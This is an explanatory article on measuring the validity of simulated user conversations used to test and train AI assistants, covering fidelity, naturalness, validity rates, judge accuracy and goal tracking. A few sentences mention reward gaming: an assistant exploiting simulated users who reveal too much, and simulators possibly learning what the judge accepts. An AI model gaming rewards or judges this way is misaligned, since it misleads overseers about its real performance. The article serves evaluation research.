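# Measuring the validity of simulated conversations

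## Simulated users and the two ways they fail

A user simulator is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. It is now usually a large language model, like the assistant, and it plays a person who wants help with a task, such as changing a flight, shortening a cover letter or finding a bug. Developers use simulators to train assistants and to test them over whole conversations instead of single questions.

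The alternative is to use real people. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) explains that dialogues with real users take time and money to collect, and that experiments with people are difficult or impossible to repeat at scale. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, with human participants. They needed 451 people to run each of 165 tasks three times with one assistant. They also ran 31 different simulators on the same tasks. A human study on that scale is feasible once, but impractical for comparing versions of an assistant every week.

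Researchers have built simulators since the 1990s, at first for spoken dialogue systems that booked travel or found restaurants. Some followed handwritten rules and always gave the same reply in the same situation, while others were statistical. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) discusses a model proposed by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini in 1997, which chose the user's next move based only on the system's last move. Such a simulated user can answer each question sensibly but name different destinations during the same conversation. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) addressed this problem by adding a goal and an agenda, which is a stack of things the user still has to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. If the goal is a bar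 that serves beer and the system offers a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack so that the user says it next.

Most of these programs exchanged labelled moves, such as a request for a phone number, so their wording hardly mattered. Wording matters with language models because the simulated user writes full sentences, and evaluators can ask whether a real person would have written them. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* that a developer can now get a general-purpose simulator by writing a prompt, whereas older simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and served one narrow purpose.

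### From the task intent to the last message

A simulator starts from a task intent, a description of the user's goal. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) have a language model write these intents by summarising real conversations. Their instructions to the model include a sample conversation of a dozen hurried questions, most of them about the online grocer Ocado, such as "weaknesses with ocado". The matching intent is only that the user wants answers to business management problems and is particularly interested in Ocado and Airbnb. Evaluators can also break a goal into sub-goals, each a single piece of information or a single request, and check them off afterwards.

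The simulator reads the intent and writes an opening message. The assistant replies to that message. It never sees the intent, so it has to work out the goal from what the user types. The simulator then reads the intent again, together with everything both sides have written so far, and writes the next message. In symbols, if $c$ is the task intent, $u_i$ the user's $i$-th message and $a_i$ the assistant's reply to it, the simulator draws message $t$ from a probability distribution

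$$P(u_t \mid c, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Because the draw is random, the same intent produces a different conversation on each run, and a simulator may enact it well one time and badly the next. So it matters what share of a simulator's conversations an evaluator can use.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flipping the Dialogue* that real users typically stop typing without telling the assistant how it did. A simulator also needs a way to end the conversation, so developers train or instruct it to output a special marker when it has finished. If the simulator never outputs the marker, the conversation stops at a fixed limit, which Gul and colleagues set at six user messages during training.

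Without an intent, the evaluator cannot steer the simulator towards the task under test. But Naous and colleagues found that a simulator given every detail just repeats the intent, so the evaluator could have sent it straight to the assistant instead. They therefore used high-level goals and left the wording and details to the simulator. Customer-service benchmarks can leave less to the simulator. A τ-bench instruction specifies the customer's goal and constraints because a program compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with one expected result.

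### One task, three simulated users

Suppose a task has this intent: "You want a dinner menu for eight people, one guest cannot eat gluten, you have to cook everything the day before, and you want a shopping list." This intent has four sub-goals.

The first simulator opens with "I am hosting a dinner for eight guests and would appreciate a complete menu. Please note that one guest requires gluten-free dishes, that all items must be prepared one day in advance, and that I would like an itemised shopping list." The assistant produces a menu and a list. The simulator thanks it warmly and ends the conversation.

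The second simulator writes "dinner ideas for 8 ppl", and the assistant suggests a lasagne. The simulator replies "ooh nice, what wine goes with that", gets the name of a wine, and ends the conversation. A reader would take the simulator for a person, but the conversation never covers the guest who cannot eat gluten, the cooking day or the list.

The third also starts with "dinner ideas for 8 ppl" and gets the lasagne. It answers "cant do pasta, one of them is coeliac". When the new menu arrives, it asks "ok can i make all of it the day before, im working saturday", then "shopping list pls", and leaves once it has the list.

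Evaluators want simulated users to have both task fidelity and naturalness, and only the third simulator has both. Task fidelity is how fully and correctly the simulated user conveys and pursues its task intent, and the second simulator lacks it. Naturalness is how closely the simulated user's messages and conduct resemble those of real users in a chosen set of conversations. The first simulator falls short on naturalness, and adding typos would not fix this, because real users also tend to reveal their requirements gradually. Some real users do put everything in the first message, though, which suggests that naturalness is hard to judge from one conversation.

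Now suppose a grader marks the assistant on whether the dinner meets all four requirements. With the second simulator, the assistant fails for serving lasagne to someone with coeliac disease, but the mistake is the simulator's, because it never mentioned the condition. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests chat assistants with simulated users, reports the simulation's fidelity alongside the assistant's score but doesn't combine them. In training, blaming the assistant for the simulator's mistakes could do more damage, since an assistant that loses marks for requirements no one mentioned might learn to question every user about allergies.

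The assistant passes with the first simulator, but it never had to ask about diets, discard a menu halfway through, or remember the coeliac guest two messages later while writing the shopping list. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulators they tested tended to volunteer information up front and to respond to an assistant's errors more politely than people did. The assistant completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models as users than with human participants.

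Unrealistic simulated users can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The assistant's scores with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so an evaluator cannot correct them by subtracting the same few points from each.

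### Prompted and fine-tuned simulators

Most simulators are prompted simulators, which are general assistant models instructed to play a user. Gul and colleagues, following Naous and colleagues, use an instruction that mentions typos and imperfect punctuation, says that users "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort", and tells the model to split information across turns without overdoing any of this. Even with this instruction, the models convey the user's intent accurately but put too much of it in the opening message and then keep repeating it.

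Naous and colleagues attribute this to companies training assistants to give exhaustive, well-structured answers free of ambiguity and grammatical errors. Adding a line about laziness to the prompt does not undo that training, and neither does using a better assistant model. They found that stronger assistants could make worse simulators, and Zhou and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict how well a model simulated users in most of the model families they tested.

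A fine-tuned simulator is a model that developers have trained further on real users' messages so that it writes like them. Ordinary assistant training teaches a model to produce the assistant's reply to a user's message. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to produce the user's messages. It learns to write the first message from the task intent alone, and each later one from the intent and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with K user messages therefore yields K + 1 training examples. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, phrases the same request in many different ways, spreads it over several turns, and is much better than prompted models at ending the conversation at the right point.

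Gul and colleagues found that UserLM-8B and similar models leave out more of the user's intent as the number of sub-goals grows, and that many of their messages address no sub-goal. These models also occasionally take the wrong role. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B opened one conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. These failures are perhaps unsurprising, because the training rewards a plausible next message and doesn't check whether the conversation as a whole conveyed the goal.

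The real messages come from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between users and ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered anyone who agreed to have their chats logged and released free access to the models behind ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 internet addresses. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

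These are real people, but a particular group of them. In a sample of the English conversations, about six in ten opened with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and most conversations in the whole collection consisted of a single exchange. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period covered by the larger release. Gul and colleagues cut about 3.2 million conversations to roughly 200,000 before using them. They removed conversations that were not in English, followed a template or had only one user message. To exclude one prolific user, they also removed everything that mentioned four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. In their work, "natural" means like the people who remain in WildChat after this cleaning, and an airline's customers may well behave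 differently.

Gul and colleagues then tried to build a simulator that meets both demands. They started from a fine-tuned simulator and trained it further with rewards for both at once. It did better than any earlier simulator they tested, though real conversations still pass their checks far more often.

Fine-tuned simulators sound more human than prompted ones, and in some situations they also keep to the task better. Naous and colleagues ran a test in which the assistant says it does not know the answer and proposes a different topic. Their fine-tuned simulators stuck to the original question more often than the prompted ones. A prompted simulator can therefore state every sub-goal and still let the assistant lead it away from its task. The prompted models also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had.

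All this makes an assistant's score hard to interpret. When Naous and colleagues had the assistant GPT-4o solve maths and programming problems for simulated users, it did markedly worse with UserLM-8B than with prompted simulators. They took the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how it would perform with people. That may be right, but UserLM-8B also conveyed somewhat less of the required information and often added demands that were not in the intent, such as a particular name for a function. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the assistant succeeded less often with each of their four fine-tuned simulators than with people. They attributed this to the simulators' poor handling of complex instructions rather than to realism.

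Either explanation can account for a low score, so evaluators have to examine the conversations to choose between them. There are usually too many for people to read, so evaluators leave much of the work to two kinds of program. A model judge is a language model prompted to score or label a conversation, for instance by counting the sub-goals the user expressed. A discriminator is a classifier trained on examples to tell real users' conversations from simulated ones.

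## Defining a valid conversation

A valid conversation is one that an evaluator can use because the simulated user pursued its goal and also behaved like a real user. Gul and colleagues turn this idea into four yes-or-no conditions. For a conversation $\tau$,

$$V(\tau)=\mathbf{1}[Q=1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[T=1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[C\ge 0.8]\cdot\mathbf{1}[N=1].$$

Each factor is 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the factors, so a conversation that fails one condition is invalid however well it does on the others. A simulator's validity rate is the average of $V$ over its conversations. The letters stand for the following:

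- $Q$, for quality, is 1 unless the simulated user makes one of three crude mistakes: copying out the task intent, repeating one of its own earlier messages, or starting to write the assistant's side of the conversation.
- $T$, for termination, is 1 if the simulator outputs the marker that ends the conversation.
- $C$ is coverage, the share of the task's sub-goals that the simulated user expresses, as counted by a model judge.
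- $N$, for naturalness, is 1 if at least one of three classifiers gives the user's messages a score of 0.5 or more on a scale from machine to human.

In the dinner example, the host who put all four requirements into a formal opening message passes on quality, termination and coverage but probably fails on naturalness. The host who changed the subject to wine sounds human but expressed only one of the four sub-goals, so coverage is 0.25. Only the host who brought up the coeliac guest, the cooking day and the shopping list as the conversation went on produced a valid conversation.

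In the evaluation, the end marker satisfies the termination condition wherever it appears, so the coverage condition is needed to detect users who leave too early. Training was stricter, because Gul and colleagues rewarded the marker only if the user had already expressed every sub-goal, and penalised it otherwise.

The simulator gets only a high-level intent, not the list of sub-goals, so it has to infer what a person with that intent would ask for.

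Gul and colleagues describe task fidelity as conveying the intent without omitting or contradicting anything, but none of the four conditions directly tests for contradictions or for requirements invented by the simulator. A host who mentions all four requirements and then insists that everything be vegan can still pass. This gap matters in practice because fine-tuned simulators such as UserLM-8B are known to invent demands.

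When Gul and colleagues applied the same test to real users' conversations, 80.2% were valid. They counted every real conversation as properly ended, and every one passed the naturalness condition, so all the failures came from quality and coverage. About 12% failed on quality. A person who gets a poor answer may well paste in the same question again, which can make the conversation invalid under this definition.

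### Why averages are not enough

Evaluators often compare simulators with real users on averages, such as message length or number of turns. Gul and colleagues object that good averages don't guarantee a single usable conversation. A simulator could raise its average coverage and naturalness while each conversation gained one at the expense of the other.

Suppose a simulator plays the dinner host in 100 conversations. In 50, it lists all four requirements in stilted prose, and in the other 50 it sounds human but mentions only the menu. Its average coverage is 62.5% and its naturalness pass rate is 50%, but none of its conversations is valid. A second simulator sounds human and covers all four requirements in 50 conversations, but in the other 50 it sounds stilted and mentions only the menu. It has the same averages, yet half of its conversations are valid.

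A simulator can score well on coverage and naturalness and still produce few valid conversations. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 with rewards for both fidelity and naturalness, and trained another version without the rewards for coverage and for ending properly. That version had slightly higher average coverage than UserLM-2.0 (89.8% against 88.0%) and passed the naturalness condition more often (81.2% against 71.8%), but only 19.0% of its conversations were valid, compared with 46.2% for UserLM-2.0. The main reason is that it output the end marker in just 30.3% of its conversations, and the share of conversations that meet every condition can't exceed the lowest of the separate pass rates.

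The joint share also has a lower limit. If conversations pass the four conditions at rates $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and $p_4$, then

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-3)\;\le\;P(V=1)\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4).$$

If each of the four conditions has an 85% pass rate, the share of valid conversations can be anywhere from 40% to 85%. In a sample of 100 conversations, 15 fail each condition. If the same 15 fail all four, the other 85 are valid. If no conversation fails more than one condition, then 4 × 15 = 60 conversations fail a condition and only 40 are valid.

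Multiplying the rates, which here would give 52%, is correct only if passing one condition doesn't change the chance of passing another. But a long, complicated task is likely to cause several kinds of failure at once.

The results for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI assistant model prompted to play the user, show the error. It passed the quality condition in 99.3% of its conversations, ended 49.8% with the marker, and passed the naturalness condition in 10.2%. These rates multiply to 5.0%, and including the coverage condition could only lower the product, but 6.7% of its conversations were valid. Similarly, UserLM-8B's three rates multiply to 9.0%, but 13.0% of its conversations were valid.

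GPT-5.6-Sol's successes are concentrated in the easiest tasks. When the task had one sub-goal, 36% of its conversations passed the naturalness condition, compared with 3% or less when there were five or more. Tasks with one sub-goal make up only a tenth of the test set (202 of 2,000 intents) but account for about half of this simulator's valid conversations. Even within these tasks, natural conversations were more likely to end properly. The simulator ended 72% of the conversations properly, so 26% would be valid if the two conditions were independent. The actual figure was 35%, because nearly every conversation that sounded human also ended properly.

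Average coverage also doesn't show how many conversations pass. On tasks with four sub-goals, an average of 75% could mean that every conversation leaves out one sub-goal, so none reaches 0.8. It could also mean that three-quarters of the conversations cover every sub-goal and the rest cover none, so 75% pass. To find the joint share, evaluators have to apply all the conditions to each conversation and count those that meet them all.

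Judging conversations one at a time doesn't show whether they vary as real ones do. A simulator that produced the same convincing dinner conversation on every run could have a validity rate of 100%, although real hosts would differ from one another. Gul and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the simulator's overall statistics with those of real users.

### What a threshold of 0.8 requires

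Sub-goals come in whole numbers, so a coverage threshold of 0.8 is stricter for some tasks than for others. A user with $n$ sub-goals has to express at least $\lceil 0.8n\rceil$ of them ($0.8n$ rounded up). The tasks in the test set have between one and seven sub-goals. A user with one to four has to express all of them, because even three out of four is only 0.75. A user with five, six or seven can leave out at most one, since 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7 all reach 0.8 but leaving out two would fall below it.

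This may explain an odd result. Validity mostly falls as tasks get longer, but between four and five sub-goals it rises from 68% to 82% for real conversations and from 32% to 37% for UserLM-2.0. UserLM-2.0 gets worse on every separate measure over the same step:

| UserLM-2.0 | Four sub-goals | Five sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90% | 85% |
| Termination | 82% | 75% |
| Naturalness pass rate | 68% | 64% |
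| Average coverage | 88% | 85% |
| Valid conversations | 32% | 37% |

The easier coverage rule is the most likely reason that more conversations pass anyway.

The arithmetic fits quite closely for real users. Their average coverage on tasks with four sub-goals is 93%, so they omit about 0.28 sub-goals per conversation. If nobody omits more than one, 28% of the conversations fail the coverage condition and at most 72% can be valid. With five sub-goals, average coverage is 96%, or 0.2 omissions per conversation. On the same assumption, every conversation passes the coverage condition, so real users can fail only the quality condition. They pass it 85% of the time, which is close to the 82% of conversations that were valid.

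Not every simulator does well under the easier rule. For the fine-tuned model from which Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0, the share of valid conversations fell from 15% with four sub-goals to 11% with five, as the share it ended properly dropped from 57% to 48%.

To measure how well a simulator handles longer tasks, an evaluator would do better to require every sub-goal, or to allow the same number of omissions, at every length. Otherwise, part of the apparent change with length comes from rounding.

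The threshold also treats all sub-goals as equally important. If the dinner task had a fifth sub-goal, such as a dessert, the host could fail to mention the coeliac guest and still reach 0.8. The conversation would count as valid, and the assistant could lose marks over a requirement that nobody mentioned. An evaluator could prevent this by making some sub-goals compulsory.

### Other rules for accepting conversations

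Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, take a different approach to simulated customers of shops, airlines and travel services. A model judge checks each conversation for 12 possible failings in four groups:

- Faithfulness covers inventing facts, mixing up details such as two orders, agreeing to something false, and withholding information that the user has.
- Policy covers breaking a constraint, for instance by revealing a budget too early, and mishandling instructions of the form "if this happens, do that".
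- Goal covers pursuing the wrong goal, leaving too early, and failing to make every request.
- Format covers a missing or misspelled end marker, stray commands or the assistant's voice in the user's messages, and getting stuck in repetition.

A conversation passes a group only if it has none of the failings in it. The researchers then calculate the share of conversations that pass each group and combine the four shares into a Composite Behavioral Score:

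$$\text{CBS}=\frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{faith}}}+\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{policy}}}+\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{goal}}}+\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{format}}}}.$$

This is a harmonic mean, so low values reduce it more than they would an ordinary average. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a simulator with pass rates of 0.95 in three groups and 0.35 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.665, so this simulator ranks below one with 0.80 in every group.

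The score can be higher than the share of valid conversations, but never lower. This is because the harmonic mean can't fall below the lowest of the four groups' pass rates, and the share of conversations that pass all four groups can't exceed that lowest rate. In the same example, that share is at most 35% and could be as low as 20%. If every group has a pass rate of 85%, the score is 85% whether 40% or 85% of the conversations pass all four.

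The best simulator that Zheng and colleagues trained had pass rates of 95.6% for faithfulness, 82.8% for policy, 74.9% for goal and about 98% for format. These rates give a score of roughly 87%, but only about 51% to 75% of its conversations could have passed all four groups.

Zheng and colleagues do judge whole conversations in another analysis, which checks whether the simulated user passed every check when the assistant completed its task. With the ordinary simulators they tested, the user broke at least one rule in 48.1% to 60.6% of these conversations, compared with 33.6% for ARGUS, their own simulator. They suggest that benchmarks use only conversations with no violations, because violations often made the assistant's job easier.

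None of the 12 checks compares the simulated user with real ones, and some may penalise natural behaviour. In one example, a simulated traveller was instructed to ask for an expensive hotel and only then to choose by price. The assistant offered two hotels, both expensive, and the traveller took the cheaper one. The judge marked the conversation down because the traveller hadn't asked for an expensive hotel, although the booking was correct and most real customers would probably have skipped that step too.

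Another rule requires the simulated user to complete a workflow exactly. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulators long instructions for booking trips. The user might have to request a hotel for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, until one was available, and later book a taxi for an hour after the train. A script determined which requests would succeed, so the researchers knew the correct sequence of bookings and failed attempts. A conversation passes only if it produces exactly that sequence, with every detail correct. The Goal Success Rate is the share of conversations that pass.

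The ban on additions makes a large difference. In one experiment, Teja and colleagues had a simulator keep a list of the options it had tried and those remaining, without noting whether the last attempt had succeeded. In 252 of 500 conversations, it booked a taxi and then went on asking for the other car models. Its success rate was 35.0%, compared with 72.6% for the same model without the list. A coverage rule would not have penalized those extra requests, because the simulator had still asked for everything it was supposed to.

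Exact completion is also very hard to achieve on long tasks. The workflows needed between 11 and 38 steps. A simulator with an independent 99% chance of handling each step correctly would complete about 90% of the shortest workflows but only 68% of the longest. Teja and colleagues found that success fell as workflows got longer.

The rate also depended on the assistant. The simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows with a version of the assistant that reported only which task had succeeded or failed. It completed 92.8% with a version that restated the details of each attempt, apparently because the details helped it keep track of what it had already tried. Evaluators should therefore report a pass rate together with the simulator and the assistant that produced it.

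Teja and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not assess human-likeness. Real customers go back and change their minds, but the workflows in the measure only move forward. A customer who booked a train and then decided to travel on Tuesday instead would fail the validity check.

A much looser rule is to reject a conversation only if it contains a critical error, which is a mistake by the simulated user that prevents even a correct assistant from completing the task. Never mentioning the coeliac guest would be a critical error if the grader checks the menu for gluten. Inventing a reason for the dinner or stating every requirement at once would not be critical errors. The conversation in which the traveller skipped a step would also pass, because the booking was right.

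This rule protects the assistant from unfair failures, but it doesn't catch successes the assistant didn't earn. For example, a user who volunteers a detail the assistant should have asked for has not made a critical error. The rule also ignores naturalness, so a simulator could write in stiff, legalistic language and still pass every time.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, instead wanted conversations for training assistants to take account of what users believe and want but don't say. Their simulator gives each user a profile and a record of changing concerns, goals and moods. The assistant that writes the example replies has access to this record, but the model trained on those replies doesn't. The researchers keep a conversation only if it passes six filters.

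Four of the filters are ordinary programs. They check that the data has the right format, that the conversation has an acceptable length and alternates properly between user and assistant, that the record of the user's state is complete, and that the conversation belongs to the assigned profile. A model judge applies the other two, scoring from 1 to 5 how consistently the user's messages fit the profile and checking for contradictions of the profile's fixed facts.

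Wang and colleagues then had people check a random sample of 1,240 conversations that had passed all six filters. The annotators judged whether the user stayed consistent with the profile, whether the conversation was coherent, and whether the replies were relevant and fitted the user's state. They accepted 1,216 of the conversations (98.06%).

That figure is the share of good conversations among those that passed the filters, so it isn't comparable with a validity rate, which counts everything the simulator produced. If the filters had removed nine conversations out of ten, the audit could still have found that 98% of the rest were good. The audit also can't measure how many good conversations the filters removed.

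The filters don't check whether the user expressed a set of sub-goals, and they don't compare simulated users with real people. A simulated user can be consistent with a profile without being natural. For example, a simulated nurse who mentions night shifts in every message fits the profile, but a real nurse asking for a pasta recipe might never bring up work.

### When to be strict

A strict rule for fidelity suits tests in which the assistant has only one way to succeed. On τ-bench, for example, one wrong order number from the simulated user makes the assistant's score meaningless. A strict rule also suits training that uses the outcome as a reward, because the assistant may learn to exploit a simulated user who reveals too much. The rule can be looser for a chat about dinner plans, since real users forget details and a good assistant may ask about them.

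Whether a valid conversation must be natural depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. An evaluator can use a stilted simulated user to test whether an assistant cancels a flight correctly once it has all the facts. But estimating how often real customers will succeed in cancelling their flights requires simulated users who reveal those facts as customers do. The rules based on the Composite Behavioral Score, exact completion, critical errors and the six filters can't establish on their own that simulated users do this.

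A looser rule is reasonable when someone will read the conversations anyway. A developer looking for faults can learn from an assistant that crashes or invents a refund policy, even if the simulated user behaved unnaturally or left out a request.

A strict definition of validity increases the computing time an evaluation needs. UserLM-2.0 produces a valid conversation in 12.6% of its attempts at tasks with seven sub-goals, so an evaluator needs about eight attempts for each valid conversation. Discarding invalid conversations also changes the mix of tasks, which is a larger problem. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the user, tasks with one sub-goal would grow from a tenth of the test to about half, and the assistant would probably look better than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting a fixed number of valid conversations for each task, provided the simulator can produce any.

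The mix of valid conversations can also differ between assistants. An assistant that restates the details of each attempt helps the simulated user keep track of the conversation, so more of its long conversations might be valid than with an assistant that replies tersely. Comparing the two only on valid conversations would then compare them on different tasks.

Developers who use simulated conversations for training don't have to accept or reject each conversation as a whole. Zheng and colleagues trained simulators on individual steps, keeping a step only if it passed every check, even if the rest of the conversation went wrong. Their simulator's Composite Behavioral Score was 83.3% on retail tasks and 85.2% on travel tasks, up from 81.9% and 84.5% when they kept steps only from conversations in which the assistant succeeded. The gains are small, but the method lets developers set a strict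 standard without discarding a good message because a bad one followed it.

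## Checking that the simulated user followed its goal

To decide whether a simulated user expressed 80% of its sub-goals, an evaluator needs a list of the sub-goals and a way to find them in what the user wrote. Mistakes in either can make a good conversation fail or a bad one pass.

### From a real conversation to a coverage score

Gul and colleagues take their sub-goals from real conversations. In one example from their instructions, a user asks whether allertine causes weight gain, whether antihistamines do, and how much weight someone can lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. A language model reads only the user's messages and writes down two goals, which are to find out whether certain drugs cause weight gain and what cutting out sugar does.

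The model then makes these goals more general by removing any detail that isn't in the task intent, the vague summary that the simulator will get. If the intent only mentions losing weight, "cutting out sugar" might become "changing your diet". Someone who has read only the intent must be able to infer each sub-goal.

Only the judge gets this list, because a simulator that had it could reach full coverage by paraphrasing it line by line, and all its conversations about the same task would look much alike. The rewriting step keeps the test reasonably fair to a simulator without the list, since no simulator could guess the 40 days.

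But coverage then partly measures how well the simulator guesses the sub-goals. Someone who wants to lose weight might ask about exercise and never think of antihistamines. A simulator that does the same misses a sub-goal, even though it pursued the intent it was given. The wrong details can also satisfy a general sub-goal. If the dinner host's sub-goal were "mention a dietary restriction", a nut allergy would count, even though the grader is looking for a gluten-free menu. The method therefore suits open-ended chat better than customer service.

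During training, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the sub-goals and the user's messages and answered with a fraction such as 3/4. For the final evaluation, Gul and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and had it label each message separately. If $G_i$ is the set of sub-goals that the user's $i$-th message expresses, and the task has $n$ sub-goals, then

$$C=\frac{|G_1\cup G_2\cup\cdots\cup G_k|}{n}$$

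for a conversation with $k$ user messages. A sub-goal counts once, however often the user returns to it.

The labelling rules give credit only to a message that expresses the sub-goal itself, so a user who has asked for sources and later types just "links" gets no credit for the second message. Thanking the assistant doesn't count, and a politely worded question doesn't count as a request for an empathetic answer. The judge also doesn't get the assistant's messages, so if the assistant offers a shopping list and the user replies "yes please", the user probably gets no credit for wanting one, although a human reader would count the reply as a request.

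Labelling each message also shows when users reveal their goals. In real conversations of up to six turns, the opening message expressed 56% of the sub-goals on average, compared with 70% to 77% for two prompted simulators. A third of real users' messages only repeated sub-goals the user had already expressed. Some repetition is therefore normal, which makes quality harder to check.

### How often the judges are wrong

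To develop the coverage judge, Gul and colleagues had GPT-5.3 score 100 conversations. They tried ten versions of the judge's instructions, each with three worked examples, and kept the version that came closest to GPT-5.3's scores. With that version, the judge's count differed from GPT-5.3's by 0.773 sub-goals on average. This figure measures disagreement between two models, so it misses any mistake that both made. It also comes from the best of ten versions, so it probably makes the judge look slightly more accurate than it is.

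An error of that size is serious for a pass-or-fail test, because overlooking one sub-goal out of four or fewer is enough to fail a conversation. GPT-5.6-Luna is probably more accurate, but Gul and colleagues give no error figure for it.

Real conversations offer an indirect check. The sub-goals were extracted from those same conversations, so real users would score 100% coverage if the extraction and judging were both perfect. They scored 96.0%. The missing 4% must come from sub-goals that the person never expressed but the extraction produced, or that the person did express but the judge overlooked. The score is therefore a poor measure of how fully people explain what they want.

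Qwen3.5-9B found only 85.6% of the sub-goals in real conversations. That was on a different set of conversations, with sub-goals from a different model, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. But this weaker judge also determined the reward for ending properly during training, so whenever it overlooked a sub-goal, it penalised a simulator that had finished.

In the quality check, an ordinary program first looks for exact copies of the task intent or of the simulated user's earlier messages. If it finds none, Qwen3.5-9B looks for near-copies and for cases where the simulated user starts writing the assistant's replies. Gul and colleagues labelled by hand 15 simulated conversations for each of these three mistakes and 15 sound ones, and again tried ten versions of the instructions. The best version was right 85% of the time and never rejected a sound conversation.

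The judge's errors were therefore all mistakes that it missed. The instructions use one example of each type, which leaves 56 conversations for the test, 42 of them faulty. An error rate of 15% is about eight conversations, so the judge let through about one in five of the faulty ones. Fewer should get through in practice, because the program catches exact copies first.

The sound conversations in this test came from a simulator, though, and conversations with real users pass the quality check less often. Their pass rate falls from 96% for tasks with two sub-goals to 82% for tasks with six. Longer conversations give people more occasions to repeat a message, and the quality judge can't detect when a bad answer justified the repetition because it isn't given the assistant's messages.

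A program can check termination by searching for the end marker, so no judge is needed. The six-message limit makes long tasks harder, because a user with seven sub-goals has to express at least two of them in one message.

### Tracking each part of the goal

Suppose a simulated customer must get a refund to a credit card, asks for one, and then accepts store credit when the assistant offers it. Coverage is complete because the customer asked for the right thing. To catch failures like this, *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called User Goal State Tracking, which follows the whole goal through the conversation.

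A language model first splits the goal into parts of five types. After every exchange, a model judge updates the status of each part:

| Part of the goal | Example | Status at the start | How the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | You live in New York | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one contradiction |
| Policy | You reveal little about yourself | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one breach |
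| Preference | You want the cheapest flight | Misaligned | Aligned once the user expresses it |
| Objective | Book a flight | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | Add one checked bag | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |

"Attempted" means that the user made a sufficient effort but something outside its control, such as a mistake by the assistant, got in the way. Mehri and colleagues count this as a success so that the simulator isn't penalized for the assistant's failures, but the judge then has to decide whose fault a failure was.

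The method finds problems that coverage would miss. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to play the user, completed or attempted at least 97.9% of its objectives in each of three sets of tasks, but it often did so in ways its instructions ruled out, keeping to only 31% to 66% of its policies.

Mehri and colleagues also read about 50 conversations by two smaller simulators and sorted the failures by hand:

- Confusing or forgetting parts of the goal accounted for 33%. One simulator was supposed to return one item and exchange another, but asked to return both.
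- Contradictions accounted for 23%. A simulated traveller without card details invented some when the booking required them.
- Ending too early, or never ending, accounted for 21%.
- Running out of turns before finishing the goal accounted for 12%.
- Concentrating on one part of the goal at the expense of the rest accounted for 11%.

Simulators seem to fail partly because they lose track of their instructions. When Mehri and colleagues showed Llama-3.3-70B the current statuses before each message, it followed 64.3% of its policies on the hardest set of tasks, up from 31.0%. On airline tasks, showing the statuses made almost no difference.

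To test the judge, ten graduate-level annotators tracked the goals in 30 conversations themselves. They agreed with the judge on 85.7% of the statuses overall but on only 72.7% for policies, the lowest of the five. The judge is therefore least reliable on policies, where the simulators appear to fail most. A policy such as revealing little about oneself is also vague enough that careful people can disagree about whether it was followed.

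The update rules can make this worse. A policy never regains its aligned status, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a breach in 2% of exchanges, independently each time. Over ten exchanges, the limit in these experiments, it would mark

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$$

of perfectly kept policies as broken. Preferences have the opposite problem, because a single mistaken "aligned" is enough to give the simulator credit. Low policy scores and high preference scores may both be partly a product of the rules.

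Mehri and colleagues then trained simulators with rewards based on these statuses, which raised average success by up to 14.1 percentage points. They measured the improvement with the same tracking method, so some of it may come from the simulators learning what the judge accepts.

### Workflows with known outcomes

An evaluator can avoid much of this judging by fixing in advance what will happen. Teja and colleagues did this with their 500 travel workflows. A workflow consists of tasks, such as travelling to another city. Each task has one or more methods, such as taking a train, or a taxi if no train is available. Each method lists steps to try in order, such as trains at six, seven and eight o'clock.

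The simulator gets about 929 words of written instructions, which cover every possibility but don't indicate which steps the script will allow to succeed. The simulator asks for a booking, the assistant turns the request into a command, and the scripted booking system returns success or failure. A program then compares the actual commands with the expected ones, so nobody has to interpret the user's wording.

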